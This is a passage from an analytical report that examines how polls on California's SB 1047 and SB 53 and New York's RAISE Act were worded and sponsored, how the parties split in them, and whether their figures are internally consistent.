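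Colson and Ball's wording comes closest to the bill, since the yearly audits, the board and the Attorney General's lawsuits it mentions were all in the final version. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also highlights the audits and the board. But Colson and Ball exaggerated the board's role by telling respondents that it would "regulate these AI models", when its main power was to approve changes to the size thresholds.

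### What the sponsors wanted from their polls

The California Chamber of Commerce was campaigning against the bill when it released its poll. Its *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024), dated 21 August, promotes an analysis by Encina Advisors, which predicted that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave if the bill passed. A week later, just before the final votes, Politico's California newsletter carried the poll. Lovely reports that the Chamber had not published the full results when the newsletter came out, but added them later that day.

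Wiener called Bold Decision's question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described a made-up bill. A Democratic strategist not involved with SB 1047 told Lovely that the question was badly biased and that AIPI's was much fairer. Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, pointed out that even this question had not produced majority opposition. Rosenblatt did not comment in time for the article.

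Lovely's criticism is mostly fair, but it compares the question with a later draft of the bill. Rosenblatt's respondents were judging the stricter July draft, which still included the Frontier Model Division. Legislators had softened the bill by the time Lovely's article appeared, and the article describes an Attorney General who could sue only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Lovely's main objection rests on the $100 million threshold, which was in both drafts.

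Supporters had just as clear an interest in the results. AIPI says it was founded partly to "shape public opinion" and wants to "pressure lawmakers to take action". In its August release, AIPI called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the version of the bill that AI companies hadn't changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) describes AIPI's July result of 59% as "overwhelming support". David Binder Research did not name its client, the Center for AI Safety, in its published memo.

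Economic Security Project Action, another of the bill's sponsors, chose the highest of three overall support figures from YouGov's poll for its headline. On the question that allowed "not sure", 78% supported the bill. When respondents had to choose between signing and rejecting it, 80% chose signing. This fell to 72% once they heard about the public computing center, a result the group left out of its press release.

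Sponsors can get a favorable result by choosing the question and then choosing which answer to publicize, so none of this means that the pollsters misreported their data. Readers who have the full question text can correct for some of the effect of those choices.

### Was the Chamber's survey a push poll?

The sponsors' polling was not push polling in the strict sense. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, defines a push poll as telemarketing disguised as research. The callers want to persuade large numbers of voters rather than measure opinion (AAPOR, 2022). They typically ask one or a few questions, all about a single candidate or issue, and call many thousands of people.

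Bold Decision's survey was useful to the Chamber because of the numbers it produced. Even if its question had turned all 1,005 people interviewed against SB 1047, the effect would have been negligible in a state with more than 20 million registered voters.

Campaigns also run message tests, which are real surveys that give respondents arguments to see how far they move opinion. AAPOR considers these legitimate even when the arguments are harsh, and says they usually have 400 to 1,500 respondents. Pollsters call a slanted item in such a survey a push question. Roll Call's *Please Don't Call It a Push Poll* (2017) warns against confusing push questions with push polls. The Insights Association's *Push polls*, a statement from the research industry's trade group, accepts that serious polls can include push questions with "explosive or even incorrect information".

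Bold Decision asked what can fairly be called a "push question," and its survey was a poor message test. To measure how far an argument moves opinion, a pollster needs to know what people thought without it. David Binder Research asked for respondents' views both before and after giving them more information. Bold Decision published only one reading, taken after the arguments, so its 46% opposition figure doesn't measure how many people the arguments persuaded.

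AAPOR also asks whether a message test contains false or misleading statements and whether it treats respondents fairly. The lines about small startups and bureaucrats' orders are hard to defend by those standards. Supporters' questions were more accurate, but David Binder Research and YouGov gave respondents only one side of the argument.

### What happens when a pollster leaves out "not sure"?

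The answers a poll offers can change its result almost as much as its description of the bill. In YouGov's September poll, 71% of Republicans nationally said Newsom should sign SB 1047, compared with 38% of Republicans in California in AIPI's July poll. YouGov offered only "sign" and "reject", while AIPI also offered "not sure", which a third of Republicans chose.

Dropping undecided respondents from AIPI's figures makes the polls more comparable. Among Republicans, 38% wanted Newsom to sign and 28% wanted a veto, so 58% of those with a view favored signing (38 / (38 + 28)). The table gives the same calculation for each group, using AIPI's results from the Future of Life Institute and YouGov's from Economic Security Project Action.

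| | AIPI: sign | AIPI: veto | AIPI: not sure | AIPI: sign, among those with a view | YouGov: sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 66% | 7% | 27% | 90% | 90% |
| Independents | 40% | 13% | 47% | 75% | 77% |
| Republicans | 38% | 28% | 33% | 58% | 71% |
| All | 52% | 14% | 34% | 79% | 80% |

The missing "not sure" option can explain essentially all of the difference between the polls for Democrats and independents. For Republicans, accounting for it reduces the difference from 33 points to 13. That remainder is about as large as its margin of error, so it could be chance. It could also reflect real differences between Republicans in California and those elsewhere, or the objections that AIPI's respondents had read a few questions earlier.

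This calculation assumes that undecided people would split like everyone else, which may be wrong. If every undecided Republican in AIPI's poll had chosen a veto, support for signing would have stayed at 38%. It would have reached 71%, matching YouGov's figure, only if they had all chosen to sign. YouGov's results, described earlier, suggest that undecided Republicans leaned toward rejecting the bill.

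Results from another pair of AIPI questions support the same conclusion for the whole sample. In its 2023 poll with Encode Justice, AIPI found that 68% wanted California to lead in setting rules for AI, while 32% preferred a business-friendly approach on the grounds that regulation would destroy jobs. When AIPI asked a similar question in July 2024, 57% chose leading, 16% chose avoiding harsh rules and 27% were unsure. The 2024 result would match the 2023 one if 11 of those 27 points went to leading and 16 to the business-friendly side. However, the 2023 question emphasized jobs more, which may have affected some people's answers.

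Differences in answer options explain very little of the gap in support between AIPI's and Bold Decision's August polls. About 10% of AIPI's respondents took no side, and 26% of Bold Decision's chose "neutral". Excluding them, support was 72% in AIPI's poll and 38% in Bold Decision's, which narrows the gap only from 37 points to 34.

### Did objections widen the party gap?

If Republicans are more receptive than Democrats to arguments about red tape and departing businesses, the party gap should be wider in polls that stated such objections. The gap was 9 points in David Binder Research's poll and 14 points in YouGov's, neither of which stated objections. AIPI's three polls of the bill, which did, give a gap of about 18 points when pooled by effective sample size. That is 6 points wider than the average of the other two polls, but the difference is within the margin of error of about 7 points.

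Part of this small difference may exist only because the gap is measured in percentage points. When a question is so favorable that 85% of Democrats agree, Democratic support has little room to grow, which limits the gap. Odds, meaning the share who support the bill divided by the share who don't, are less affected by this ceiling. Democrats' odds of supporting the bill were 1.7 times Republicans' in David Binder Research's poll, 2.3 times in YouGov's, and 2.1 times in AIPI's pooled results. By this measure, the parties were no further apart when respondents read objections.

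Comparing questions within one poll avoids some of the problems of comparing pollsters. In July, AIPI asked about the bill's five duties on developers without giving arguments, and the party gap averaged 15 points. The gap was 27 points when it asked about the whole bill and gave arguments. But the whole bill included the Frontier Model Division, which had a 32-point gap even without arguments, so either the bill's content or the objections could explain the wider gap.

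The September poll gives some evidence that hearing objections does not widen the gap between the parties. The share siding with the bill was 7 points lower in both parties after the longer set of arguments than after the short one, so the gap stayed at 15 points. The longer arguments may not have caused the drop, because people may find it easier to support a bill than to agree with everything its supporters say. Still, if objections mainly worked on Republicans, the gap should have grown.

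These polls suggest that objections more likely lower support in both parties than mostly drive Republicans away. They can't show whether the Chamber's arguments would have the same effect, because Bold Decision published no results by party. An argument about state bureaucrats and lost jobs could plausibly have divided voters more than one about open-source AI.

### What random assignment would add

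Polls that differ in wording usually also differ in their dates, samples, draft of the bill and earlier questions, which weakens all these comparisons. Even the two August polls, which are unusually similar, can't show which part of Bold Decision's text mattered. It could have been the fines, the new agency, the earlier question about jobs or the absence of any argument in favor.

A pollster can solve this by writing two versions of a question and randomly choosing which one each respondent sees. The two groups will then differ only by random variation, so any larger difference in their answers must come from the wording. With 500 people per version, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points, small enough to easily detect an effect near 37 points.

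Testing whether objections widen the party gap would require a far larger sample, because it means comparing two gaps, each with its own error. To establish a 6-point widening at the 95% level, a pollster would need roughly 850 Democrats and 850 Republicans for each version. If a quarter of the sample were Republicans, that would take about 6,800 Californians, before any loss from weighting. None of the published polls on SB 1047 was nearly that large, and none of the pollsters reported assigning different descriptions of the bill at random.

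Researchers have run such experiments on AI regulation in general. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. The positive messages lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidizing it. This is good evidence that arguments about AI's benefits can reduce support for regulation, as the Chamber's pollster seems to have expected. The effect may differ in size for arguments about jobs or biological weapons.

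*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports broad support for regulating AI across seven countries. It also studied which forms of regulation people prefer, using a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare policies with randomly varied features. Political ideology made no difference to general support, but that result comes from a separate analysis that did not rely on random assignment. That analysis also pools all seven countries, including China, so it can't rule out a party gap among Americans.

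Several other recent surveys included costs or counterarguments, though they are weaker evidence than an experiment. The nonprofit Fathom surveyed 2,036 people in early 2026, and Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% if it required the United States to cede control. After the University of Maryland's CISSM gave respondents arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats favored the treaty, so hearing objections doesn't always leave the parties divided.

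Two polls from 2026 disagree about how much the parties differ on AI regulation itself. In June, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies, pairing most options with their strongest objection and asking some questions in several versions. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), calls the partisan differences "negligible" and says voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) also found a majority for stricter rules, even if they might mean losing the lead in AI to China, but Republicans were clearly more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. The two pollsters used different objections and different policies. Republicans may react more strongly to the prospect of falling behind China than to other objections, but a pollster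 would have to assign the objections to respondents at random to find out.

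## What is known about party opinion on SB 53?

No pollster appears to have published results by party for a question that named or described SB 53. The closest evidence is a summer 2025 survey of California adults, which asked about several ideas in the bill without naming it. Republicans supported whistleblower protections almost as widely as Democrats did, but more Republicans opposed a public computing cluster than supported it.

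The sponsors of SB 1047 paid for two polls on it, and AIPI ran several more. Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, said in a July statement that SB 53 reflected a "common-sense consensus". The statement quotes SB 53's other two sponsors but cites no poll.

One possible reason is that the bill took shape late. Wiener announced its transparency requirements on 9 July. According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, the Assembly amended the bill again on 5 September, less than four weeks before Newsom signed it. But YouGov polled voters on SB 1047 in a similarly short period, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. Supporters may also have felt less need for polls because SB 53 required less of companies than SB 1047.

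Of the polls taken after SB 53 was signed, Public Policy Polling's *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026) comes closest to measuring party opinion on the bill. It asked voters in one congressional district about "existing California laws" on AI's worst dangers, but it did not name SB 53 or report answers by party.

Polls on SB 1047 are a poor substitute for polls on SB 53. The party gap on SB 53 might have been narrower, because the bill creates no new regulator and a proposed regulator divided the parties more than anything else in AIPI's July 2024 poll. But the gap could also have been wider, because by mid-2025 a Republican president was promoting AI and some Republicans in Congress were trying to block state AI laws.

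### What the Carnegie survey asked

YouGov surveyed 1,601 adults in California from 27 June to 24 July 2025 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Carnegie's team chose the questions after workshops with outside advisers in December 2024 and January 2025. The workshops took place months before Wiener added the transparency requirements to SB 53. Carnegie published the results on 9 October, ten days after Newsom signed the bill.

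The Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organization, funded the survey. Neither it nor Carnegie sponsored SB 53, so the survey is more independent than most of the polling on SB 1047. However, Carnegie scholars contributed to the expert report that Wiener used to rewrite the bill.

The table shows the results most relevant to SB 53, in percent, with two broader questions for comparison. The party gap is in points.

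| Question | All | Dem. | Rep. | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers who report illegal uses of AI: support | 79 | 86 | 84 | 2 |
| The same: strongly support | 60 | 71 | 56 | 15 |
| Require safety tests and a plan to prevent harm: agree | 77 | – | – | – |
| Put safety before innovation: strongly agree | 53 | 60 | 46 | 14 |
| Create a public computing cluster: support | 45 | 56 | Below 42 | Above 14 |
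| Make AI safety a nationwide effort: agree | 67 | 76 | 68 | 8 |
| Protect workers from losing jobs to AI: support | 69 | 79 | 58 | 21 |

The survey's margin of error is 3.4 points, which implies an effective sample of about 830. Carnegie does not give the size of each party group, but assuming 45% Democrats, 25% Republicans and 30% everyone else reproduces most of its totals. For example, 76% of Democrats, 75% of Republicans and 56% of independents thought AI was important to the national economy. The assumed shares give a total of 0.45 × 76 + 0.25 × 75 + 0.30 × 56 = 69.8, and Carnegie reports 70. The effective sample would then include about 370 Democrats and 210 Republicans, so the margin of error on a gap between the two parties would be roughly 6 to 8 points.

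By that standard, the 2-point gap on whistleblowers is indistinguishable from zero, while the 14-point gap on putting safety first is probably real.

### Whistleblower protection and safety testing

The 84% of Republicans who support protecting whistleblowers are endorsing something SB 53 relies on. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, explains that after legislators dropped the independent audits, the state's chance of catching a company that broke its own safety commitments depended mostly on insiders speaking up.

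Respondents were endorsing a version of the policy that is easier to support than SB 53's, though. Carnegie asked about employees who speak out when their employer uses AI "in ways that violate the law". SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Some people who would protect an employee who reports illegal conduct might hesitate to protect one who thinks a lawful product is too dangerous. Carnegie also gave respondents no argument against the policy, such as the risk that employees would leak trade secrets.

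Democrats were 15 points more likely than Republicans to strongly support the idea, but the gap almost disappears when people who "somewhat" support it are included. Strong agreement also differed more than total agreement when Carnegie asked whether making AI safe should be a nationwide effort by government, industry, universities and civil society. Democrats were 8 points more likely than Republicans to agree, but 15 points more likely to agree strongly. Reporting only total support can therefore make the parties look more alike than they are.

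Support for whistleblower protection was higher in both parties than in the full sample. Using the party shares above, support among everyone else was about 64% ((79 − 0.45 × 86 − 0.25 × 84) / 0.30). Much of this group may pay less attention to politics. Among registered voters, 83% supported the policy, compared with 60% of unregistered adults. In the full sample, 8% opposed it, so most of those who didn't support it took no side.

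The question about testing is closer to the bill's main requirements, but Carnegie reports no party split for it. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that government should make AI companies test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm, including 57% who agreed strongly. If 85% to 90% of Democrats and 65% to 70% of everyone else agreed, the Republican figure would be between 62% and 77%. This guess assumes independents were less supportive than Democrats, as they were on most of Carnegie's questions. It is at least compatible with AIPI's 2024 poll, in which 59% of Republicans supported tests for catastrophic capabilities.

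Even results broken down by party would not show what Republicans thought of SB 53, because the question combines two duties, a plan and tests. SB 53 requires the plan but sets no standard for the tests, and respondents might have cared mostly about the tests. The question also refers to "government" rather than California, so a Republican who wanted federal rules and no state law could agree with it.

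### The public computing cluster

Respondents were much less enthusiastic about having California create a public cloud computing cluster for AI research. Among Democrats, 56% wanted the cluster, while 42% of Republicans opposed it. Carnegie describes the Republican opponents as a plurality, so fewer than 42% of Republicans can have supported it. If 40% of respondents in neither party supported it, Republican support would have been about 31%, and the party gap about 25 points.

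This is a marked change from July 2024, when Republicans in AIPI's poll supported a public computing platform by 46% to 15%. The 27-point difference in opposition is well beyond its margin of error of about 10 points. Republicans may have changed their minds, but the questions also differed. Carnegie told respondents that the state of California would create the cluster, with the goal of AI that was "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable for all". The wording of that goal may have put off some conservatives. In the same survey, 89% of Democrats but only 66% of Republicans were concerned that AI systems might disfavor disadvantaged people.

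The question's wording was nonetheless fair to the bill. According to the legislature's floor analysis, CalCompute, the computing cluster SB 53 promotes, is also meant to expand "safe and equitable" research. But the question made the project sound more certain than it was, because the law only sets up a consortium to design a framework for it.

The plan for CalCompute divided Californians by party more than whistleblower protection did. Transformer calls the plan "uncontroversial", which may have been true among people who follow AI policy. The SB 1047 polls showed a similar pattern, with Republicans accepting most duties on companies but being less supportive of new state projects. Republicans' support for SB 53 therefore probably depends in part on whether a description of the bill mentions CalCompute.

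Averaging these results would also be the wrong way to estimate support for SB 53, because Republicans in AIPI's July 2024 poll liked SB 1047 less than they liked most of its provisions. A question about SB 53 itself might have produced a similar gap, especially if it named the bill's Democratic author.

### Safety, innovation and catastrophic risk

Among Republicans, 46% strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation, compared with 60% of Democrats. These figures exclude people who only somewhat agreed, so they do not show that most Republicans preferred innovation. Just 3% of all respondents strongly disagreed. The statement was also easy to agree with because it did not mention any downside to putting safety first, such as a slower economy or China gaining a lead.

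Respondents could choose several risks as their greatest concerns, and 38% chose the use of AI to build or obtain chemical, biological or radiological weapons. More chose loss of privacy (72%), spam or fraud (65%) and cybersecurity (61%). According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts with models that give expert-level help in making such weapons or nuclear ones.

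Klaus and colleagues note that the low figure could reflect either a considered judgment or a lack of awareness. The other 62% did not choose this risk from the list, but they may still have been concerned about it. The bill also covers serious harm from models acting without meaningful human oversight, and 56% of respondents put loss of human control among their greatest concerns. That concern only loosely matches the bill's definition, but it suggests that the figure for weapons understates interest in the bill's subject.

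This result affects how to read the SB 1047 polls that mentioned biological weapons. If most Californians don't ordinarily consider weapons a leading AI risk, these polls may have measured support among people who had just heard an unusually alarming reason to support the bill. Carnegie doesn't report responses about this risk by party, so it is unclear whether the effect would be larger for Democrats or Republicans.

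### Whom did each party trust to regulate AI?

Days after Carnegie's survey ended, POLITICO and two research centers at the University of California, Berkeley, the Citrin Center and the Possibility Lab, polled California voters on whom they trusted with AI policy. POLITICO's article *California Republicans trust tech companies as much as Trump on AI* (2025) reports that 58% of Republicans trusted American tech companies to make good decisions about how to develop and regulate AI, compared with 43% of Democrats. Republicans trusted the federal government about as much, at 59%.

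The pollsters surveyed 1,445 registered voters in English and Spanish from 28 July to 12 August. *California voters support EV tax incentives, but are wary of sales mandates* (Nieves, 2025) describes findings on electric cars from the same poll. The stated margin of error of 2.6 points matches that of a simple random sample of this size, so it seems not to account for weighting or for the extra Hispanic voters in the sample. Even if these two factors halved the effective sample size, the margin of error on the 15-point gap in trust would be only about 9 points, assuming the same party shares as in Carnegie's survey.

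People who trust companies can still want them to follow rules, so this result doesn't show that Republicans would have rejected SB 53, though such trust may make regulation seem less necessary. In the same poll, 63% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats favored labels on AI-made images, according to *Poll shows California policy influencers want harsher social media laws than voters* (2025). SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do about safety, which someone who trusts them might consider a small burden.

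Trust in California's government is more relevant because the state enforces SB 53 and receives the incident reports. POLITICO says that Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to trust the state government with AI, but gives no figures. Neither party, nor the state or federal government, had the trust of more than half of all voters.

Voters may prefer whichever government their own party runs. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats nationwide were more concerned than excited about AI. Yet 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI well, compared with 36% of Democrats, according to a 2025 Pew poll cited by The Washington Times (2026). With Donald Trump as president, Republicans had more reason to trust federal regulators, while Democrats had more reason to trust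 California's, because their party ran the state. A question about SB 53 that stressed the state's role might therefore have produced a wider party gap than one that described only the companies' duties.

Differences in experience with AI are a less likely explanation. DHM Research's *Californians are using AI at work but still doubt its payoff* (2026) found that 56% of employed Democrats and 53% of employed Republicans in California used AI at work at least sometimes.

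Low trust in government does not necessarily reduce support for regulation. In the *2025 California AI Compass*, a survey by the advocacy group TechEquity, 70% of Californians wanted government safeguards on AI, although only 35% trusted the state government and 32% the federal government to control it. Many people must therefore want safeguards from institutions they don't trust. Some Republicans also seem to trust tech companies while doubting that ordinary people will benefit from their products. In the same survey, 55% of Republicans expected the gains from AI to go mainly to corporations and a small elite. If that figure and POLITICO's 58% both hold for the same population, at least 13% of Republicans hold both views. These voters could plausibly support a disclosure law like SB 53, but there is no published polling on this.

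## What did New York voters say about the RAISE Act?

There appears to be only one published poll of New Yorkers on the RAISE Act. Beacon Research interviewed 1,002 registered voters online from 15 to 20 May 2025 and found that 84% supported the bill and 8% opposed it. Support was 87% among Democrats, 82% among Republicans and 71% among unaffiliated voters. No other poll on any of the three bills found Republican support that high. But the firm has published too little for anyone to check the result, and some of its figures are hard to reconcile with each other.

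The only source for New York voters' answers about the RAISE Act is Shelter's *NEW POLL* (2025), an article by the head of Beacon Research. The political news site Empire Report ran it as "sponsored content" on 9 June, three days before the State Senate passed the bill (New York State Senate, 2025). The label suggests someone paid the site to run the article, but it doesn't show who paid for the survey.

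Shelter aimed the article at legislators. He told them that voters would reward politicians who backed the Act, since 64% would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported it and 4% less likely. Shelter has long polled for the New York State Democratic Assembly Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to the Assembly, where Bores, the bill's author, sits. The article names no client for the poll and gives no sign that Bores or the committee commissioned it.

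Beacon Research does not seem to have released the questionnaire or the crosstabs. Shelter also doesn't explain how the firm found its respondents or weighted their answers. He gives a "credibility interval" of 3.5 points, a term some pollsters use instead of "margin of error" for online samples not drawn at random. HarrisX disclosed more about a February 2024 survey of 1,008 New York voters on Empire AI, a proposed computing center for university research. Empire Report's *NEW POLL*, which announced the survey, lists the traits HarrisX used for weighting, including region, race and education.

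If Shelter's interval works like an ordinary margin of error, the effective sample was about 780 people. If its party shares were similar to those in the state's voter registration, about 370 would be Democrats and 180 Republicans. The margin of error would then be about 6 points for the Republican figure and about 7 points for the 5-point gap between the parties. The poll is therefore compatible with no gap, or with the 9-point gap that David Binder Research found on SB 1047.

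Some of the support may have been shallow. Shelter reports that 60% of voters thought the Act would make families safer and 9% thought it would not. Since 84% supported the Act, at least 24% must have supported it without saying it would make families safer. Some may have had other benefits in mind, such as a more secure power grid, and others may have seen no reason to object.

### What did respondents think the bill would do?

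Shelter says the Act would require companies to test their most advanced AI systems before release for catastrophic risks, such as disruption of the power grid and "automated criminal activity." If the tests revealed serious threats, companies would have to add reasonable safeguards or answer to the Attorney General.

This wording closely follows the text that David Binder Research and YouGov used for SB 1047. The main difference is that Shelter mentions automated crime instead of biological weapons and a disrupted financial system.

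Shelter may have adapted this description from Beacon's survey question or written it for the article. If respondents read the description and no objections to the bill, the 82% among Republicans should be compared with the 73% and 71% in those two polls, not with the 44% to 57% in AIPI's. Wording would then explain much of the apparent difference between Republicans in New York and California. The remaining 9 to 11 points would be slightly more than sampling error normally produces.

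Beacon also found 86% support for Hochul's plan to reform car insurance in a poll of 1,004 registered voters, and amNewYork reported that the consensus extended across Democrats, Republicans and independents. This suggests that support in the mid-80s across parties need not reflect anything special about AI. It doesn't prove that Beacon's questions were slanted, since cheaper car insurance is naturally popular.

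Shelter's summary of the bill is also incomplete. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports in *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* that amendments removed two of the original bill's four key requirements before it passed. Shelter doesn't mention the remaining two, which were having a safety plan and disclosing major security incidents.

The law Hochul signed differs even more from his description. Phillips-Robins and Singer explain that companies can choose their own methods and standards for testing and reducing risk, but must then follow what they have published. The law doesn't specify tests that a model must undergo. A company that discovered a serious danger would have to follow its own plan, which could be stricter or looser than the "reasonable safeguards" in the article.

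Shelter names only the Attorney General as an enforcer. The final law also gives enforcement and rule-making powers to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to the New York State Senate. That could matter to Republicans in particular, because those in AIPI's July 2024 poll were much less supportive of a new state regulator than of duties on companies.

Supporters kept citing the result after the bill passed. Care2's online petition, *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act*, repeats Shelter's description almost word for word but says that 84% of New Yorkers support "the bill's goals". This is a weaker claim than Shelter's, since a voter can share a bill's goals and still dislike the bill. The petition's letter to Hochul describes different duties, namely publishing and following safety protocols and reporting major incidents. It also says that the bill covers only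 developers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars, which Shelter doesn't mention.

### Do the figures add up?

Beacon's total should match the weighted average of its party figures. Both come from the same respondents, so sampling error can't cause a mismatch, and readers can check the published numbers even without crosstabs.

If the sample had two Democrats for every Republican, roughly the ratio in New York's registration, support among the two parties combined would be (2 × 87 + 82) / 3, or 85.3%. Overall support was 84% and support among unaffiliated voters was 71%, so unaffiliated voters would have made up about 9% of the sample, since (85.3 − 84) / (85.3 − 71) = 0.09. Allowing for rounding in every figure, their share could have been as high as 16%.

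Unaffiliated voters made up 25.1% of New York's active voters in February 2025, according to a state enrollment table posted online by Warren County. Democrats made up 47.5% and Republicans 22.9%, and the rest belonged to minor parties. *LATEST VOTER ENROLLMENT DATA SHOWS DEMS CONTINUE TO SLIP, REPUBLICANS INCH UPWARDS* (2025), a review by the public interest group NYPIRG, found that unaffiliated voters have outnumbered Republicans since 2020.

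Pollsters who ask about party identification get similar shares. Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026) puts independents at 26% of New York's registered voters. In a June 2026 poll by the Siena Research Institute (2026), independents and members of minor parties together made up 29%.

Weighted by party registration, Beacon's party figures imply total support of about 82%. Minor parties and rounding can't explain the difference. Even if all minor-party members had supported the Act and every party figure had been rounded down by half a point, the total would have been 82.9%, which rounds to 83%.

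Shelter also gives results by region and race, which can be tested in the same way. The table uses voter registration for party and region, counting Nassau, Suffolk and Westchester counties as the suburbs. For race, it uses the racial makeup of Siena's June 2026 sample.

| Breakdown | Reported support | Assumed share of voters | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Democrats 87%, Republicans 82%, unaffiliated 71% | 47.5%, 22.9%, 25.1% | 82% |
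| Region | New York City 87%, suburbs 82%, upstate 83% | 38%, 22%, 40% | 84% |
| Race | White 90%, Black 97%, Hispanic 79% | 64%, 14%, 11% | 90% |

The regional figures fit the published total of 84%. The figures by race give a higher total unless support was only about 38% among the 11% of voters outside those three racial groups. That is possible but would be strange, since support was at least 71% in every group Shelter lists.

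There are several possible explanations for the party figures:

- Beacon may have counted leaners as Democrats or Republicans, as YouGov probably did in its poll on SB 1047, leaving only a small group without a party. However, "unaffiliated" in New York usually refers to people who registered without a party.
- The sample may have included too few unaffiliated voters, and Beacon may not have corrected for this.
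- The article may contain a typing error. If support among unaffiliated voters was really 81%, the registration shares would give a total of 84%.
- Shelter may have mixed weighted and unweighted results, or taken the total and the party figures from different versions of the question.

The party figures could all be accurate in the first two cases, but the other two would put at least one published number in doubt. The way Beacon counted leaners would not explain the figures by race. There is no good way to choose between these possibilities without the crosstabs.

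If the Republican figure were the only wrong one, it would have to rise to about 92% to produce the published total, so the mismatch doesn't in itself suggest that Shelter overstated Republican support. The low figure for unaffiliated voters is more unusual. Independents were at least as supportive as Republicans in all five polls of SB 1047 with party figures, but 11 points less supportive in Beacon's poll.

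### Other polls of New Yorkers

No pollster seems to have asked New Yorkers about the Act again, either while Hochul was deciding whether to sign it or after the amendments. The Siena Research Institute, which is independent and polls the state regularly, asked two related questions in 2026 and published the results by party.

In March, the Siena Research Institute asked 810 New York residents whether AI's advantages outweigh its disadvantages or the disadvantages are too great. Siena's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* (2026) reports that 43% thought the disadvantages were too great and 37% disagreed. In June, Siena told 1,120 registered voters about measures the legislature had just passed and asked whether each would be good or bad for New York. One was a one-year moratorium on new permits for large data centers, which house the computers used for AI and other online services.

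| Siena question (2026) | Democrats | Independents and others | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's advantages outweigh its disadvantages | 39% | 29% | 46% |
| AI's disadvantages are too great | 44% | 49% | 31% |
| Data center moratorium: good for New York | 53% | 40% | 40% |
| Data center moratorium: bad for New York | 16% | 24% | 27% |

In the Siena Research Institute's March crosstabs, Republicans were 13 points less likely than Democrats to find AI's disadvantages too great. The margin of error on that gap is about 9 points, so the difference is probably real. This makes it a little surprising that Beacon found almost no difference between the parties, but the two results are compatible, because someone who thinks AI does more good than harm can still want companies to test it.

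Independents were the most negative about AI in Siena's survey, yet unaffiliated voters were the least supportive of the RAISE Act in Beacon's poll. Perhaps many of these voters distrust both AI companies and the state government, though neither poll tested this.

Siena asked about a real restriction on the industry, a moratorium on data centers, and let respondents answer "in the middle". About a third of Republicans did so or gave no opinion. Among respondents who took a side, 60% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought the moratorium would be good for the state. This is weak evidence about frontier AI rules, because people can favor a moratorium out of worry about electricity bills or land use. But it is the closest thing to an independent measure of how New York's Republicans and Democrats view limits on AI companies, and it shows a wider gap between them than Beacon's poll does.

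Siena's question about priorities offered six issues, such as the cost of living and crime, but not data centers, and less than a majority of Republicans called the data center moratorium good for New York. These results don't support WSHU's *New statewide poll shows voters put affordability, data center moratorium at top* (2026), a public radio report that presents the moratorium as a leading priority for voters of all parties.

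Two other sets of polls included New Yorkers but don't show what each party's voters in the state thought. In January 2026, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten competitive House districts, including New York's 17th. The institute's *New Polling* combines the results from all ten districts, which average only 283 respondents each.

The other polls covered the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in which Bores was running. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reports that a poll from Public First Action, a group that favors stronger AI safeguards, put Bores first with 20%. A poll from Leading the Future, a network of political committees that had spent $1.95 million on ads attacking Bores, put him at 11%. The article reports only which candidate voters preferred, not whether the RAISE Act influenced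 their choice. Because the polls covered a Democratic primary, they also couldn't show what Republicans thought of the act.

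## Were legislators and party leaders more partisan than voters?

Republican legislators were much less supportive of SB 1047 than Republican voters. Only 2 of the 17 Republicans in the California State Assembly voted for the bill, while at least 44% of Republican voters supported it in each poll. Democratic members supported it about as widely as Democratic voters did.

Votes on the other two bills don't all follow this pattern. At least seven of the ten Republicans in California's Senate voted for an early version of SB 53, and most Republicans in New York's Senate seem to have voted for the RAISE Act. Several of SB 1047's best-known opponents were Democratic leaders.

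### How the Assembly voted on SB 1047

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) puts the final count on 28 August 2024 at 48–16. It lists names without parties, but matching each name to the member's party gives this split:

| | Aye | No | Not voting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 (74%) | 7 (11%) | 9 (15%) | 62 |
| Republicans | 2 (12%) | 9 (53%) | 6 (35%) | 17 |

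The two Republicans who voted aye were Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. The gap in support between Democratic and Republican legislators was 62 points, compared with about 18 points among voters in AIPI's three polls of the bill, which when pooled put support at about 70% among Democrats and 52% among Republicans. Republican legislators were 40 points less supportive than Republican voters, while Democratic legislators were only 4 points more supportive than Democratic voters.

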